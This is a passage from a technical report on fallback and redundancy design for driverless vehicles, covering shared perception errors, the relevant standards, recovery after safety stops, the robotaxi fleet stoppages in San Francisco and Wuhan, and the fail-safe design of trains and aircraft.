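In the other tests, when two planners proposed dangerous paths but the world models were correct, every design with a check avoided a collision, so shared errors are mainly a problem of perception. When the first channel missed a pedestrian and the second missed a car, every design with more than one channel avoided a collision. The Safety Shell's clearest advantage was in handling false detections. When the second channel reported a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, the basic doer/checker car braked at 8 m/s² and ended its trip, while the Safety Shell car braked at an average peak of 0.2 m/s² and continued.

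### Why copies share errors

Random hardware faults usually have local causes, such as a cracked solder joint, which do not affect a second computer. The errors of a learned component come from its training data, its labels and the scene in front of it, and a second network may share all three. If both networks were trained on images with very few wheelchairs, both may be bad at detecting wheelchairs, even if their architectures are very different.

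Even a small overlap matters a great deal. Suppose each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. With $p$ as the miss rate and $\beta$ as the shared fraction, the joint rate is

$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-5} + 0.09 \times 10^{-5} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

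which is about 50 times the independent figure. The second channel then reduces missed pedestrians by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000. A third channel with the same weakness would only reduce the joint rate from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000, because almost all the remaining misses are shared ones.

No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines two limits for systems that combine several detectors. The upper limit is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and the lower limit is the share that all of them get right. In the paper's example, two detectors examine a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. A rule that accepts any detection scores two out of three, but it would also accept any false detections.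 A rule that requires agreement scores one out of three. Adding detectors tends to raise the upper limit and reduce the lower one, so the choice of rule becomes more important.

### How often cameras and LiDAR miss the same object

Networks that use different sensors should share fewer errors than two camera networks. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera network and a LiDAR network separately on the same nuScenes scenes, which contained 187,544 labeled objects, and recorded whether each network found each object. The last column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both networks would miss an object if their errors were independent.

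| Distance from the car | Camera network misses | LiDAR network misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The errors overlap at every distance. Within 10 meters, where a miss is most dangerous, both networks miss the same object 1.8 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The LiDAR network misses 16% of all objects in that range, but 28% of the ones that the camera network misses.

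The ratio of 1.8 is well below the factor of 50 in the earlier sum, but these networks miss so many objects that the ratio could not have exceeded 5.3. It could be much higher for networks that rarely miss anything, and the nuScenes data cannot show how high.

The miss rates do not measure how often a car would overlook a person. They come from single moments, while a car follows objects over time. Cao and colleagues also counted an object as missed if a network placed it too inaccurately or reported it with low confidence, and many of the objects were far away or partly hidden.

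When a pedestrian was far away and returned few laser points, both networks failed in 82% of cases. Such a person is also small in the camera image, so distance makes detection harder for both sensors. The sensors complement each other better on some other objects. For example, 17% of traffic cones were found by the camera network alone, compared with 3% of trucks. Within 10 meters, adding the camera network reduced the share of missed objects from 15.6% to 5.2%, so the second sensor helped considerably even though its errors were not independent.

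Faults can also affect several sensors before their data reaches any network. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives calibration and software faults as examples. If the car's record of where a sensor points is slightly wrong, every object from that sensor appears in the wrong place, although the sensor seems to work normally. A frozen or delayed image has a similar effect when the software combines it with newer data.

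The usual remedy is to make the channels as different as possible. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, lists ways including separate development teams, training data, labeling rules, hardware and sensors. (Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.) The report also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but this is even harder than demonstrating a monitor's catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that two networks jointly miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million, engineers would need about three million independent cases without a joint miss.

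### A fallback that is broken when the car needs it

A fallback that shares no errors with the main system can still fail for an ordinary reason. If the main brake controller breaks, the fault shows up the next time the car brakes. A broken backup controller is what engineers call a dormant fault, because it has no effect until the car needs the backup, which may be months later.

The risk depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a backup fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ and a test every $T$ hours finds and fixes any failure. The chance of a failure in one interval is about $\lambda T$. On average the failure happens halfway through, so the backup is then out of action for half the interval. Its average unavailability is therefore

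$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If a backup fails once per 100,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours, $U$ is 0.005, so the backup is broken one out of every 200 times the car needs it. Testing it every 10 hours, perhaps at the start of each shift, reduces this to one in 20,000.

That figure assumes a perfect test. If the routine test finds only 90% of failures, and the rest remain until a full inspection every 5,000 hours, the unavailability is about 0.0025, or one in 400. Nearly all of it comes from failures that the routine test misses, so running that test more often would barely help. The engineers would gain far more from a test that covers more of the backup.

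A good routine test therefore uses the backup for its real job. At the start of a shift, the backup controller can apply the brakes while the car is parked, and a technician can disconnect the main power supply to check that the reserve supply carries the load.

Fault injection goes further by testing the whole chain. Engineers cut power to the main computer, freeze a camera image or corrupt a message, then record whether the monitor detects the fault, the switch happens in time and the fallback can drive. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a toolkit for injecting sensor faults. TR 5469 suggests altering a network's individual weights, the numbers it learns in training, to imitate hardware faults. It cites research that found deep networks fairly insensitive to such errors.

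None of this detects a fallback network that works as built but no longer suits the road. Engineers can check that its weights and processor are intact by feeding it stored images and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. The network may still do badly on a new type of scooter, or after a repair that moved the camera slightly. The formula for $U$ does not cover these weaknesses, because no routine test would find them.

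Running the fallback continuously on live data and comparing its results with the main system's at least gives engineers a chance to notice problems. The Safety Shell does this with all its channels. It can also shorten a channel's consideration time if that channel has recently proposed dangerous paths, which makes the arbiter slower to choose it. The simulated trips were too short to test this feature.

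### Whether the fallback may contain learned components

One side of this debate argues that the final backup should contain no learned components. Engineers can analyze a short program that groups LiDAR points and brakes for anything solid, and its mistakes should have different causes from a neural network's. Hanselaar and colleagues note that designers often keep backup world models simple because simplicity gives them more confidence in the result.

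The opposing argument is that software without learning recognizes people too poorly to serve as a fallback. If it cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a bush, it will brake either too often or too late. Leaving out learning also does not make the fallback independent of the main system. If both use the same LiDAR, mud on its window leaves both without usable LiDAR data.

The earlier calculation helps show where each side is right. Suppose the main network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If a crude detector misses one in 20, independently of the main network, both will miss the same pedestrian in 5 cases out of 100,000. A learned detector that misses only one in 1,000, but shares 5% of its misses with the main network, gives almost exactly the same joint rate. So the crude detector is about as good for checking a working main system. But if the main computer fails, the fallback has to drive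 alone, and the crude detector would then miss 50 times as many pedestrians as the learned one.

This suggests using both. A learned network could guide the car during the fallback, while a simple obstacle check could still make it brake. The network could add obstacles to the car's model of its surroundings but never remove one that the simple check has found. The car would sometimes brake needlessly for plastic bags and other harmless objects.

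#### What the standards allow

TR 5469 does not prohibit a learned fallback. It describes three architectures, which engineers can use separately or together:

- a backup made without AI, which may be as simple as switching the power off;
- a supervisor that keeps the AI component's actions within safe limits;
- several learned components whose outputs go to a voter.

A monitor that triggers the backup may use AI if its developers can justify its independence from the main system. The report also cautions that if a supervisor's limits are too tight, the learned component ends up imitating the limiter, so there is little point in having the learned component.

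In the November 2022 draft, which Mariani (2023) presented in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, redundant learned components were an option only when neither a non-AI backup nor safe limits were available. The published text lists them alongside the other options. The draft's order of preference seems the better advice, given how much learned channels can overlap.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what the AI does and how well engineers can assure it. The report's example classification has these usage levels:

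| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can make its decisions automatically | A network that steers the car to a stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automated decisions | A network used only for diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that helps to write its software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that changes how often the emergency brake has to act |
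| D | Isolated from the safety function | A passenger's voice assistant |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I but need additional methods for Class II. For Class III, no known methods could reduce the risk sufficiently when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, so whether a learned fallback is acceptable depends on whether its developers can make a case that it belongs in Class II. At every level except D, the classification also assumes that the system does not keep learning in service.

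*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem. An AI model predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows the prediction to the plant's operators, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional logic. The AI is at level D because the shutdown works without it. This arrangement is harder to achieve in a driverless car, because the car's equivalent of a shutdown also has to detect the road.

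TR 5469 provides guidance, and its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to provide requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and developers will use it alongside existing safety standards. The series is unfinished. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the standard as under development in October.

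*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* questions how TR 5469 fits AI subsystems into a larger architecture, and treats their verification in safety-critical uses as unresolved. If it remains unresolved, many deep learning models will be hard to place in Class II, whatever TS 22440 eventually requires.

### How much redundancy a vehicle needs

Redundancy costs money, adds weight and creates more parts that can fail, so designers need a way to decide what to leave out. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a paper from November 2026, bases the decision on the ODD and on what the car has to do after each fault. Its model car has 18 parts: eight sensors, four actuators, and two each of computers, network paths and power supplies. The paper tests the car in six city conditions, including night, rain, fog and pedestrian zones. After a fault, the car's perception must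 keep at least 70% of its normal performance if the car is to drive on, or 50% if it only has to carry out a minimal risk maneuver.

When the policy was to keep driving after sensor failures, even the full set of parts fell short in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed. The same hardware passed when the policy was changed to stop the car after it lost all its cameras, all its LiDARs or all its radars. Across all the single-sensor removals, the number of additional shortfalls also fell, from 292 to 73, when the car stopped after any type of sensor fault.

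The rear camera was the only part the designers could simply remove. Transferring functions between parts gave them more options. The most profitable transfer moved half of the rear LiDAR's contribution to the front LiDAR and saved 5.5% of the car's lifetime cost. This result shows how abstract the model is, because the car's body blocks a front LiDAR's view of the area behind it. The paper treats such transfers as candidates that engineers would still have to check.

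All of its inputs are invented, so the numbers don't show how many sensors a real car needs. The cost calculation leaves out towing and lost service after a stop, so it understates the cost of the stopping policy. Its formula for combining sensors also ignores failures with a common cause, and Cao and colleagues' results suggest that correcting for these could make a substantial difference.

Companies have published some details of the backups in their vehicles. Waymo's 2021 safety report lists a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, along with backup braking, steering and power. Hanselaar and colleagues cite the same report for an example of a simple fallback similar to automatic emergency braking. Cruise's cars carried a secondary driving system for partial failures of the main one. In the Safety Shell comparison, the design with two extra world models draws on a 2018 proposal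 from Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, to build perception channels in completely different ways. These descriptions show which parts have a backup, but they don't report how often a second perception channel misses the same people as the first, which would show how useful the second channel is.

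## After the stop: recovery, remote operators and stranded fleets

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC) still has to leave it. The rules say a lot about how to stop and much less about what comes next, although a stopped car can endanger people for as long as it stands there. Getting it away takes several steps:

1. Find out why the car stopped.
2. Check what still works, and whether anyone is close to the car or underneath it.
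3. Decide whether to wait, move a short distance, rejoin traffic or call a tow truck.
4. Carry out the decision, and monitor the car for a while if it drives on.

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 started moving again one-twentieth of a second after it stopped, which left no time for the first two steps.

### Who may restart the car

Under the EU rules, as Kröger and Brettin summarize them, a fully automated car may leave an MRC only after its own self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to interact with the system before it resumes operation. A car that stopped for a fog bank could restart by itself under the EU rules once the fog lifted, but not under the ISO standard.

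It is fairly easy to confirm that a technician has replaced a broken sensor, but harder to confirm that a functional insufficiency has been fixed. Suppose a car stops because its detector cannot recognize a carnival float, even though the car passes every self-test throughout. Once the float has gone, an operator can confirm that the triggering condition has passed, but the weakness is still in the network and the next float may stop the car again.

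The European Commission's 2022 text defines an on-board operator, who sits in the vehicle, and a remote intervention operator, who may do the same tasks from elsewhere if it is safe. Either may restart the automated driving system (ADS) or confirm a maneuver that it proposes while the car is standing still. After a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), either may also ask the ADS to use its remaining abilities to move the car to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. The ADS performs the driving task throughout, and neither operator may drive the car.

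This evacuation move is hard to reconcile with the rule on self-checks, because a car that needs it usually still has the problem that made it stop. The move is best read as an exception to that rule, but the definition does not specify how much damage would rule it out. The speed limit also makes the move better suited to city streets than to highways. A car that needs 20 meters to cross into the next lane takes 12 seconds at 6 km/h. A vehicle approaching at 100 km/h covers 333 meters in that time, so the ADS or the operator would have to see at least that far back.

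Germany and Switzerland divide the work differently, according to Kröger and Brettin. In Germany, the ADS proposes one or more maneuvers, and the operator accepts or selects one. If the car asks for an alternative, the operator has to suggest one, and the car carries it out only if the ADS accepts it. If necessary, the operator deactivates the ADS. In Switzerland, when the ADS cannot leave the MRC by itself, someone at the scene has to move the car. Kröger and Brettin call this person "a remote driver present on site", so it is unclear whether the person sits in the car or stands next to it with a controller.

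The German arrangement gives both the person and the machine a veto. This helps when one of them detects something that the other has missed, but not when both rely on the same faulty information. The Cruise robotaxi's software had not detected that a pedestrian was under the car, so it would presumably have accepted an operator's suggestion to pull over.

None of these rules covers what to do when a car can't be fixed at the roadside or has only partly failed, for example by losing its backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedures for these cases to the manufacturer's operating manual.

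### Staying, moving or rejoining traffic

The right decision depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin sort the reasons for an MRM into three groups: driving failures within the operational design domain (ODD), reaching the limits of the ODD, and events that the designers did not consider. A car that stopped for heavy rain can wait for the rain to end, but waiting won't help a car with a dead power supply. After an event that the designers did not consider, the operator may have to work out what happened before any procedure applies.

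The decision also depends on where the car has stopped. In a highway lane, the case for moving it to the shoulder is strong, but the attempt can make matters worse. The operator's connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers who have grown used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. If the car is already on the shoulder, rejoining fast traffic from a standstill may be riskier than staying put, even if the car is working perfectly. Moving the car is less risky on city streets, where speed differences are smaller and drivers often see stopped vehicles.

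The risk model used earlier for choosing a stopping place can also help an operator decide whether to move a stopped vehicle, provided the operator counts only the time left until help arrives. In that invented example, standing in a highway lane caused one death per 2,000 hours, and standing on the shoulder was ten times safer. If a recovery crew is 20 minutes away, moving to the shoulder is worthwhile only if the move kills someone less than about once in 6,700 attempts. If the crew is six minutes away, the limit is about once in 22,000. A move that made sense just after the stop may therefore be a mistake once help is close.

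To examine such decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" for five of their reasons. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes/no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases the car could start the maneuver safely and reach an MRC. In some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, which raises the question of whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road for a while to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective ADS.

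The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Their branches have no probabilities, so they show what an operator might face but not how often. In some branches, both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its MRM would end that way, even if it can handle the normal driving there.

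### What the operator can see

The remote operator of a stranded car has to understand the scene, check the car, perhaps talk to the passengers, and plan a way back into traffic. Operators have to do this suddenly, often after having little to do for hours, and each may be responsible for several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors, though fewer as they gain experience.

Remote operators get most of their information from the car, so the problem that stopped it can also limit what they see. If mud covered a camera, the operator's view from that camera is blocked too. If the perception software missed something, a display of detected objects will also omit it. Raw video is safer in this respect because a person can recognize a pedestrian that the software missed. But it shows only what the cameras cover, and it needs a good connection, which may be what failed. A nearby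 traffic camera, a passenger or a police officer can provide information that doesn't depend on the car's sensors.

Kröger and Brettin think an improved ADS could check its own health and plan most of its return to traffic, but they expect outside help to still be essential while such cars are new. They analyze only single, privately owned cars and warn that fleets raise further problems, such as a shoulder too small for several vehicles.

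### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of the dark intersections with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle of the intersections.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer even though they were not broken.

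Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January. The company later gave California's utilities commission three figures, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, almost twice per car. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without having to be retrieved. Some of the stoppages may have been ordinary traffic jams that also held up human drivers for minutes.

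The remaining 4% come to about 64 cases. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals in its account of a March 2026 city hearing. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably a count of stoppages rather than cars.

The city's filing gives the following times for the effects on emergency services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way for other units |
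| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car stops on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about that car |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a street near a burning building |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Staff call again about the first car; Waymo suspends its service at about this time |
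| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

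Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets, because a suspension stops new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck. Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise accident appears above, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the company take its cars off the road, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

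Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the March hearing it apologized and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has per car, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

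### July 4, 2026

The next large stoppage in the city had a different cause. In a letter described in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Mayor Lurie wrote that Waymo cars struggled with the crowds around the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks even before the show began. By the end, cars had stopped in travel lanes and trapped shuttle buses behind them. More than 30 Waymo cars blocked the event's only parking area for hours.

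Waymo blamed the July 4 stalls on severe congestion and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Some cars drove away once traffic cleared, but crews had to tow others that ran out of charge while idling. The company reported no injuries. Benzinga cites a report that the jam hindered emergency routes, but this is much weaker evidence than the dispatch records from December.

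The flat batteries show that a stopped car can lose its ability to recover just by waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car gets stuck with 10 kilowatt-hours left and its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. Its battery will be empty after three hours and 20 minutes. A parked car can switch most of this equipment off, but a car in a traffic lane has to keep enough of it running to move when the traffic does. Fleet managers therefore need to send cars away from a growing jam while the cars still have the energy and room to leave.

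The update for dark traffic lights would not have helped with the July jam, which had a different trigger. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, this time on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

Lurie asked the state to make companies prove, before they deploy driverless fleets, that the fleets can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns. A federal bill described in KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) would require emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would give officials a way to keep driverless cars out of an emergency area. Both proposals should help a city clear the road after a fleet stops, though neither would directly prevent the stop.

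### Wuhan, March 2026

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the Apollo Go service of the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. Calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, the passenger heard a recorded message citing a "network issue". The passenger could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. A trip of about 20 minutes took almost two hours. Videos posted online showed that other drivers had run into some of the stationary cars.

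Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a driving software failure. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The ring-road car's behavior supports Zhu's explanation. It left the main carriageway once its emergency call system had responded, so its steering and brakes still worked, and it could probably have reached the roadside much earlier. In Smith's terms, the expected condition was a stop outside the traffic lane, which the car achieved only after someone or something outside it responded.

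Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the stoppage and resumed it in August, but only in outlying districts. Within weeks, China also halted new permits for automated driving nationwide, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. It was issuing them again by late July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

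### Why a sound fallback can fail for a fleet

Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, since an operator answers within moments and the car drives on. The fallback depends on a free operator, a working network and room on the road for the stopped car. Hundreds of stopped cars can use up the operators, network capacity and road space at the same time.

A single power cut or flood can also stop many cars in a fleet at once, because they all run much the same software and can share a weakness, just as two channels in one car can.

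**Operators.** A simple model shows how quickly a backlog forms. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $\lambda$ the number of requests per hour from each moving car, $c$ the number of operators and $\mu$ the number of requests each operator can answer per hour. If the moving cars would send more requests than the operators can answer, cars accumulate in the queue until the two rates match. The average wait is then about

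$$W = \frac{N}{c\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

This example uses the figure of 829 cars from San Francisco, but the other inputs are invented. With 20 operators who each answer 60 requests an hour, the company can handle 1,200 an hour. On a normal day each car might ask for help once in ten hours, which would keep fewer than two operators busy. If a power cut raises the rate to four requests per car per hour, the average wait grows to 26 minutes, and about 530 cars are standing still at any moment. If the fleet doubles with the same staff, the wait rises to 68 minutes. SFMTA therefore has a good reason to ask that emergency requirements grow with the size of the fleet.

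In this example, reducing the number of requests works better than adding staff. At one request per car per hour, the same 20 operators can keep up without a lasting backlog. Waymo's software update is meant to reduce requests. The drawback is that operators check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark intersections, where a mistake could cause a serious crash.

ISO's requirement for human involvement could make the bottleneck worse, because every car that had reached an MRC would need a person before it could resume. But the rule probably would not apply to most of the December stoppages. A car waiting for an answer has not necessarily given up the driving task, so its stop may not count as an MRC, even though it holds up traffic in the same way.

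A lost connection can stop many cars and cut them off from the people who could restart them. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting remote driving to places where a car can stop by itself. This protects each car from a blind stop, but the whole fleet may still stop at the same time. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that Apollo Go's "safe stop" function may not have allowed for such large failures. A car that can find a parking place without a connection would cause much less disruption.

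A stopped car blocks the cars behind it, including others from its own fleet. The president of San Francisco's firefighters' union told KQED that when several robotaxis drive one behind another, one confused car at the front can turn the rest into "paperweights". The jam also delays the crews coming to retrieve them. Firefighters may then have to move the car themselves, first by using hand signals, then by talking to the company through the car's speaker, and finally by driving it away. Kröger and Brettin cite research on "concerted" MRMs, in which several vehicles coordinate their stops. This might at least keep them from trying to stop on the same stretch of roadside.

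Average figures for a fleet can hide this danger. The earlier example allowed one stop in a highway lane per 25,000 hours of driving, assuming that recovery takes half an hour. A fleet of 829 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet that limit with either one isolated stop every three days or a simultaneous stop of every car about every seven years. But if crews could clear only 20 cars an hour, the average wait after the mass stop would be about 21 hours. A safety case must therefore set a separate limit for simultaneous stops and use a recovery time that depends on how many cars are waiting.

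### Whether stopping prevented crashes

Operators can reply that a blocked street is better than a crash. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution". An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the Wuhan stoppage was probably a deliberate safety response. Waymo's supporters add that its cars have a better safety record per mile than human drivers.

The argument is plausible for a single uncertain car at a dark intersection, where a wrong decision could kill someone within seconds and a short wait usually does little harm. No injuries were reported in any of the three mass stoppages, which is also consistent with the argument. But in Wuhan, stopping caused some collisions, and passengers sat for up to two hours beside moving traffic.

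The available data do not show how many crashes the stops prevented. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings suggest that its cars usually handle dark signals well, which if anything weakens the case for so many checks. But even if none of those crossings led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. The 7,000 crossings also exclude intersections where a car stopped and waited, which may have been the most difficult.

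Crash rates per mile are even less informative about mass stoppages, because they cover mostly normal days and don't count an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. SFMTA's filing records that delay but not what happened to the patient. A fair comparison would need the length and place of each stoppage, which Waymo has kept confidential, and the harm from delayed emergency services. It would also need data on how often an operator's answer changed the car's plan. If operators almost always confirmed the plan, most of the waiting in December prevented nothing, but if they often corrected it, the checks were worth keeping and Waymo needed more people to answer them.

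## Choosing between stopping and carrying on

Stopping is a cheap precaution for some machines and an accident in itself for others. Three questions help a designer choose between fail-safe and fail-operational design:

- Is there a safe state wherever the machine goes?
- How long does the machine take to reach it?
- What does a needless stop cost?

After a fault, the rest of the machine has to keep working for as long as it takes to reach a safe state. The more harm or disruption a needless stop causes, the fewer false alarms the designer can accept. This matters especially for learned components, because their monitors are often wrong.

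| Machine | Safe state | Time to reach it | Cost of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Standing outside the traffic lanes | Seconds to minutes | Danger to and from the traffic behind |
| Train | Standing on open track | About a minute | Delay, or possible panic in a tunnel |
| Aircraft | Standing on a runway | Often tens of minutes | A diversion |
| Walking robot | Sitting or lying down | Seconds, with the motors on | Lost work, or a fall if the motors lose power |
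| Insulin pump | A fixed low dose, for some hours | Almost none, once it detects the problem | Less precise control of blood sugar |

### Trains

A train on open track is close to the ideal fail-safe machine. The rails steer it, signals keep other trains away, and passengers are usually safe in a stationary carriage. However, a freight train braking at 0.5 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 67 seconds and 1.1 kilometers to stop, so it has to detect an obstacle from at least that far away to avoid hitting it.

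Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyze a design for driverless freight trains at up to that speed. Two cameras watch the track. A neural network, the only learned part, interprets one camera's images, and conventional image processing interprets the other's. The fallback works as follows:

1. If either channel reports an obstacle, a voter reports an obstacle. If both do, it uses the shorter of the two distances.
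2. If the channels disagree for some time, the voter also reports a fault.
3. Three such pairs feed a second voter. Unless all three pairs agree, the train brakes immediately.
4. If fog or snow blinds the cameras and at least one channel detects this, the train makes an emergency stop.

This arrangement makes missed obstacles rare, because all six channels have to miss the same one. It also makes false alarms more common, because any one channel can stop the train. If each channel raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, the train brakes needlessly about once in 167 hours. Gleirscher and colleagues do the calculation only for missed obstacles. That priority is defensible for a slow freight train on open track, where a needless stop mainly causes delay.

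Stopping in a tunnel can be the wrong response. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), a train with a defect that could affect its running should stop before it enters. After an incident inside, it should drive out or continue to the next rescue point, where firefighters have water and passengers have a way out. These points may be up to 5 kilometers apart, or 20 if the trains have better fire protection. At 80 km/h, a train covers 5 kilometers in just under 4 minutes and 20 kilometers in 15 minutes, so a burning train may need working motors and brakes for 15 minutes. Stopping on a long bridge is a similar problem, because passengers have nowhere to go if they leave the train.

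Passenger alarms follow the same logic. When a passenger pulls the alarm, the driver has 10 seconds to acknowledge it before the train brakes automatically, according to a guide from the intergovernmental rail organization OTIF (2026). A driver who responds in time can keep going and stop somewhere safe. BSI's standard for these alarms, *Railway applications*, expressly includes this option. At a platform, the train stops automatically because help is already there.

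A driverless train has nobody on board to acknowledge the alarm. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British rail regulator, leaves the decision to controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping point. The train brakes automatically instead if there is an obstacle on the track, a derailment or a door forced open. It is therefore fail-safe for dangers that get worse as it moves, but keeps running for dangers that are easier to deal with further on.

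The British guidance also says that only an authorized person should restart a train after its obstacle detector has stopped it, and that this person must first record the suspected cause and how it was resolved. There may be little time for this in a tunnel, where the European Commission's rules treat any unplanned stop of more than 10 minutes as a risk. The stop itself is harmless, but it can lead to panic, and passengers may climb out among the hazards of the tunnel. A false alarm from a learned detector could have the same result.

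### Aircraft

An aircraft has a safe state only on the ground. Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for when the pilot is incapacitated. It takes control, selects an airport, talks to air traffic control and lands. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start by itself. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that regulators first certified the system in May 2020 and that it is available on more than 15 models. The Pilatus PC-12 Pro received American and European approval in September, according to *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026).

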